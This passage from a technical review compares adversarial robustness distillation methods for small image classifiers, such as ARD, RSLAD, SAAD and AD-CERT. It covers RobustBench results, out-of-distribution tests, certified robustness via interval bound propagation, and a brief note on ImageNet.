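| SAAD, Bartoldson2024 WideResNet-94-16 | 46.46% | 50.34% | 73.71% | 3.9 | 14% |
| RSLAD, Bartoldson2024 WideResNet-94-16 | 46.46% | 44.42% | 73.71% | −2.0 | −7% |

When the teacher's robust accuracy is between 50% and 60%, students close more than half of the gap between the baseline and the teacher. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD closes only a seventh of the gap. SAAD still gains more points than RSLAD does in the first row, because SAAD's teacher is 27 points ahead of the baseline and RSLAD's is only 4 points ahead. The share of the gap closed is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but it shows how little of a very strong teacher's extra robustness the student gains.

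The share also depends on the baseline. Replacing the TRADES network in the second row with the ST network lowers CGARD's share from 72% to 57% and its gain from 4.8 points to 2.5.

About two-thirds of RSLAD's gain over TRADES doesn't require a larger or more robust teacher. When Zi and colleagues used the TRADES ResNet-18 as the teacher, the new ResNet-18 reached 50.75%, a gain of 1.5 points. Using the WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher raised the gain to 2.3 points. Longer training explains some of the improvement, since TRADES itself rose from 49.23% to 49.50% when they trained it for as long as RSLAD.

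### Choosing a teacher against choosing a method

In Lee and Chung's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD reaches 50.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with the LTD WideResNet-34-20 as its teacher and 40.57% with the Gowal2021 WideResNet-28-10, a difference of 10.0 points. The seven methods they tested with the LTD teacher span only 4.0 points, from 48.67% to 52.69%.

The same conclusion holds across the full set of 15 RobustBench teachers, so it does not depend on the two teachers being an extreme pair. The averages below come from the reported results for every combination of those teachers and six methods.

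| Method | Average over 15 teachers | Least robust student | Most robust student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 45.2% | 40.64% | 50.82% |
| IAD | 45.2% | 40.52% | 50.55% |
| AKD | 45.2% | 40.61% | 50.95% |
| RSLAD | 47.6% | 41.08% | 52.21% |
| AdaAD | 49.1% | 42.87% | 53.24% |
| IGDM | 49.6% | 43.92% | 53.45% |

The methods differ by up to 4.4 points when averaged across teachers, while the teachers differ by up to 10.1 points, from 41.8% to 51.9%, when averaged across methods. ARD, IAD and AKD average less than the 46.46% that TRADES reaches without a teacher, so TRADES alone would usually have done better than one of these three methods with a teacher picked at random from this list.

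The choice of method still matters, and its effect is more predictable than that of the teacher. AdaAD beats RSLAD with all 15 teachers, by an average of 1.5 points. When Lee and Chung add IGDM to AdaAD, the combination beats AdaAD alone with 14 teachers and ties with the other. Its average lead is only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a single comparison.

The 10-point effect of the choice of teacher partly reflects how long the students trained. Overfitting late in training accounts for about half of the gap between students of teachers with high-confidence outputs and students of teachers with low-confidence outputs, so testing each student's best checkpoint would shrink that gap. The size of the effect also depends on which teachers are compared, and leaderboards rank networks by their own robustness, whether or not they work well as teachers.

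### Better training without a teacher

PGD-AT and TRADES date from 2017 and 2019, and newer training methods without a teacher are harder to beat. One of these, squeeze training, uses two altered versions of each image within the permitted limit, one chosen to raise the network's loss and one to lower it.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 trained directly with ST scores 83.43% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.01% under AutoAttack. A student distilled with ARD from a much larger ST-trained network scores 83.29% and 50.01%. Training the small network directly with ST therefore worked as well as training a large network with ST and distilling it with ARD.

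Distillation has a clearer advantage with MobileNetV2. With this network, ARD beats ST under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and is also more accurate on clean images. CGARD leads ST by 2.5 points on both datasets with ResNet-18, but by 3.7 and 3.0 with MobileNetV2. This supports the original argument for distillation, that the smallest networks have the most trouble becoming robust by themselves.

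Even the best methods have little advantage over ST when the attacker can't see the student. Li and colleagues generated attacks against three other robust networks and tried them on the ResNet-18 models. CGARD beat ST by less than 0.4 points on all six combinations of network and attack, and ST beat RSLAD on five of them.

SAAD averages the student's weights late in training, a step that alone raised RSLAD's accuracy by 6 points with the Gowal2021 teacher. Lee and Chung added weight averaging to the rival distillation methods but give no results for PGD-AT or TRADES with it. SAAD's lead of almost 4 points over TRADES may therefore come from weight averaging as well as from the teacher.

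### ResNet-18 on RobustBench

The public leaderboard gives a wider view of what a small network can do. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list nine downloadable networks of the ResNet-18 type for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, of which the seven most robust are:

| Entry | Extra images in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal2021 | Generated | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Rade2021 | Additional dataset | 89.02% | 57.67% |
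| Rade2021 | Generated | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| Rebuffi2021 | Generated | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| Sehwag2021 | Generated | 84.59% | 55.54% |
| Addepalli2022 | None indicated | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| Addepalli2021 | None indicated | 80.24% | 51.06% |

The other two entries come from work on making adversarial training faster and score 43% to 44%. The newest papers on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024. The list doesn't record whether a network had a teacher, but none of the ResNet-18 entries comes from a paper with "distillation" in its title.

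Among networks that show no sign of training on extra images, distillation has at most a small lead. The best entry comes from a paper on data augmentation. Lee and Chung's SAAD student of the LTD teacher scores almost the same, with 85.78% clean accuracy and 52.69% robust accuracy. Their most robust student, at 53.45%, is 1 point ahead of that entry. Huang and colleagues' AdaAD student, which trained with a larger perturbation limit, is almost 2 points ahead at 54.23%.

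Extra images make a much larger difference. All five networks that used them are 1.3 to 4.3 points more robust than the best of these distilled students. The size of a ResNet-18 therefore does not limit its robustness to the low fifties, where these students score. The students may score lower because they all trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 images.

Two of the five networks were also among Lee and Chung's 15 teachers. Students of the 58.50% network reached between 43.62% and 50.46%, depending on the method, although their architecture is nearly the same as their teacher's. Distillation on the original images thus left them at least 8 points below what a network of this size can reach with generated images. Giving the students generated images too would show whether a teacher still helps when data is plentiful.

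### Unfamiliar attacks and shifted images

AutoAttack stays within the limit on pixel changes used in training, and the test images resemble the training images. OODRobustBench relaxes both conditions. One part measures accuracy on shifted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, with and without an attack. The other uses six kinds of attack that were not used in training, some with larger pixel limits and some with no simple pixel limit.

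Lee and Chung ran these tests on ResNet-18 students of the Gowal2021 WideResNet-28-10, a confident teacher:

| Method | AutoAttack, usual images | Shifted images, no attack | Shifted images, attacked | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 73.92% | 25.87% | 18.25% |
| IAD | 40.70% | 73.80% | 25.97% | 18.63% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 74.97% | 27.25% | 20.77% |
| AKD | 40.95% | 73.87% | 25.99% | 18.25% |
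| AdaAD | 43.27% | 74.36% | 27.43% | 20.62% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 71.19% | 30.40% | 24.83% |
| SAAD-C | 49.72% | 76.34% | 34.52% | 26.06% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 74.47% | 35.36% | 27.19% |

SAAD keeps most of its lead over IGDM on shifted images, at 5.0 points compared with 5.6 on the usual ones, but the lead shrinks to 2.4 points against unfamiliar attacks. SAAD is about as sensitive to the shift as the other methods. Every method scores 13 to 16 points lower on attacked shifted images than under AutoAttack on the usual ones, and SAAD scores 15 points lower.

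The usual measures also don't capture some differences between methods. RSLAD and ARD are equally robust under AutoAttack here, but RSLAD is 2.5 points better against unfamiliar attacks. IGDM is more accurate than ARD on ordinary clean images (85.67% vs. 84.39%) but 2.7 points less accurate on shifted ones.

The table has no row for PGD-AT or TRADES, so it can't show whether distillation itself helps under these conditions. SAAD and SAAD-C are also the only methods in the table that use weight averaging.

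### Weak classes

Average robust accuracy does not show whether some classes are easier to attack than others. A network with 75% robust accuracy on half the classes and 25% on the other half has the same 50% average as one that scores 50% on every class. The two networks would perform very differently under attack in a system that has to recognise one particular kind of object.

Distillation could narrow or widen such gaps. The teacher has its own weak classes, and its soft labels for them may be less accurate. Fair-ARD (2023) addresses this by giving difficult classes more weight in the student's training. Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD, 2024) instead adjusts the temperature of the soft labels separately for each class. The comparisons by Zi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Lee and Chung include only averages over all classes, so a method's lead in them might come from classes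 that were already easy to defend.

### Distillation with a guarantee

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program proves that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound.

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are hard to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combined ARD's main term with a loss that makes proofs easier:

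(1 − α) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x′) ) + α · (upper bound on the student's worst-case loss)

The upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose two pixels both have the value 100 and an attacker may change each by up to 8. Each then lies between 92 and 108. If the network calculates twice the first pixel minus the second, the result lies between 76 and 124. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is certainly robust on that image. The ranges usually become too wide from layer to layer, so training has to keep them narrow.

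This method, AD-CERT, uses the same seven-layer network for both the teacher and the student. Its closest rival without a teacher is MTL-IBP, which combines the same kind of upper bound with ordinary adversarial training on hard labels. CC-DIST, the method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, matches the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

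| Dataset and limit | MTL-IBP, no teacher | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the three in every row, but its lead over MTL-IBP is only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which tuning could explain. On Tiny-ImageNet, an earlier setting of one hyperparameter gave AD-CERT a certified accuracy of 27.68%, slightly below MTL-IBP. AD-CERT's 4-point gain in clean accuracy on that dataset is more convincing, and CC-DIST gains almost 8 points.

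Changing the architecture helped much more than adding a teacher. SortNet, a network built so that small changes to the image can cause only small changes in its output, reached 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher.

Making robustness provable also lowers clean accuracy a lot. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student scored 53.69% on clean images, almost 20 points below its teacher's score, and 36.69% under AutoAttack, 5 points below. But the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, whereas the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images it tried.

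Melis and colleagues also ran distillation without the upper bound, again with the same architecture for teacher and student. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a PGD-AT teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its students scored 41.64% with ARD's main term and 42.38% with RSLAD. Neither student matched the teacher, unlike the ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues distilled from another ResNet-18, so a second round of training doesn't always make a network more robust.

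### ImageNet

All the comparisons above use images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and Lee and Chung leave larger datasets such as ImageNet to later work. Shao and colleagues tested on ImageNet with a perturbation limit about a tenth of the usual one for CIFAR. ARD was the only method from the tables above that they tried there, and it did not converge.
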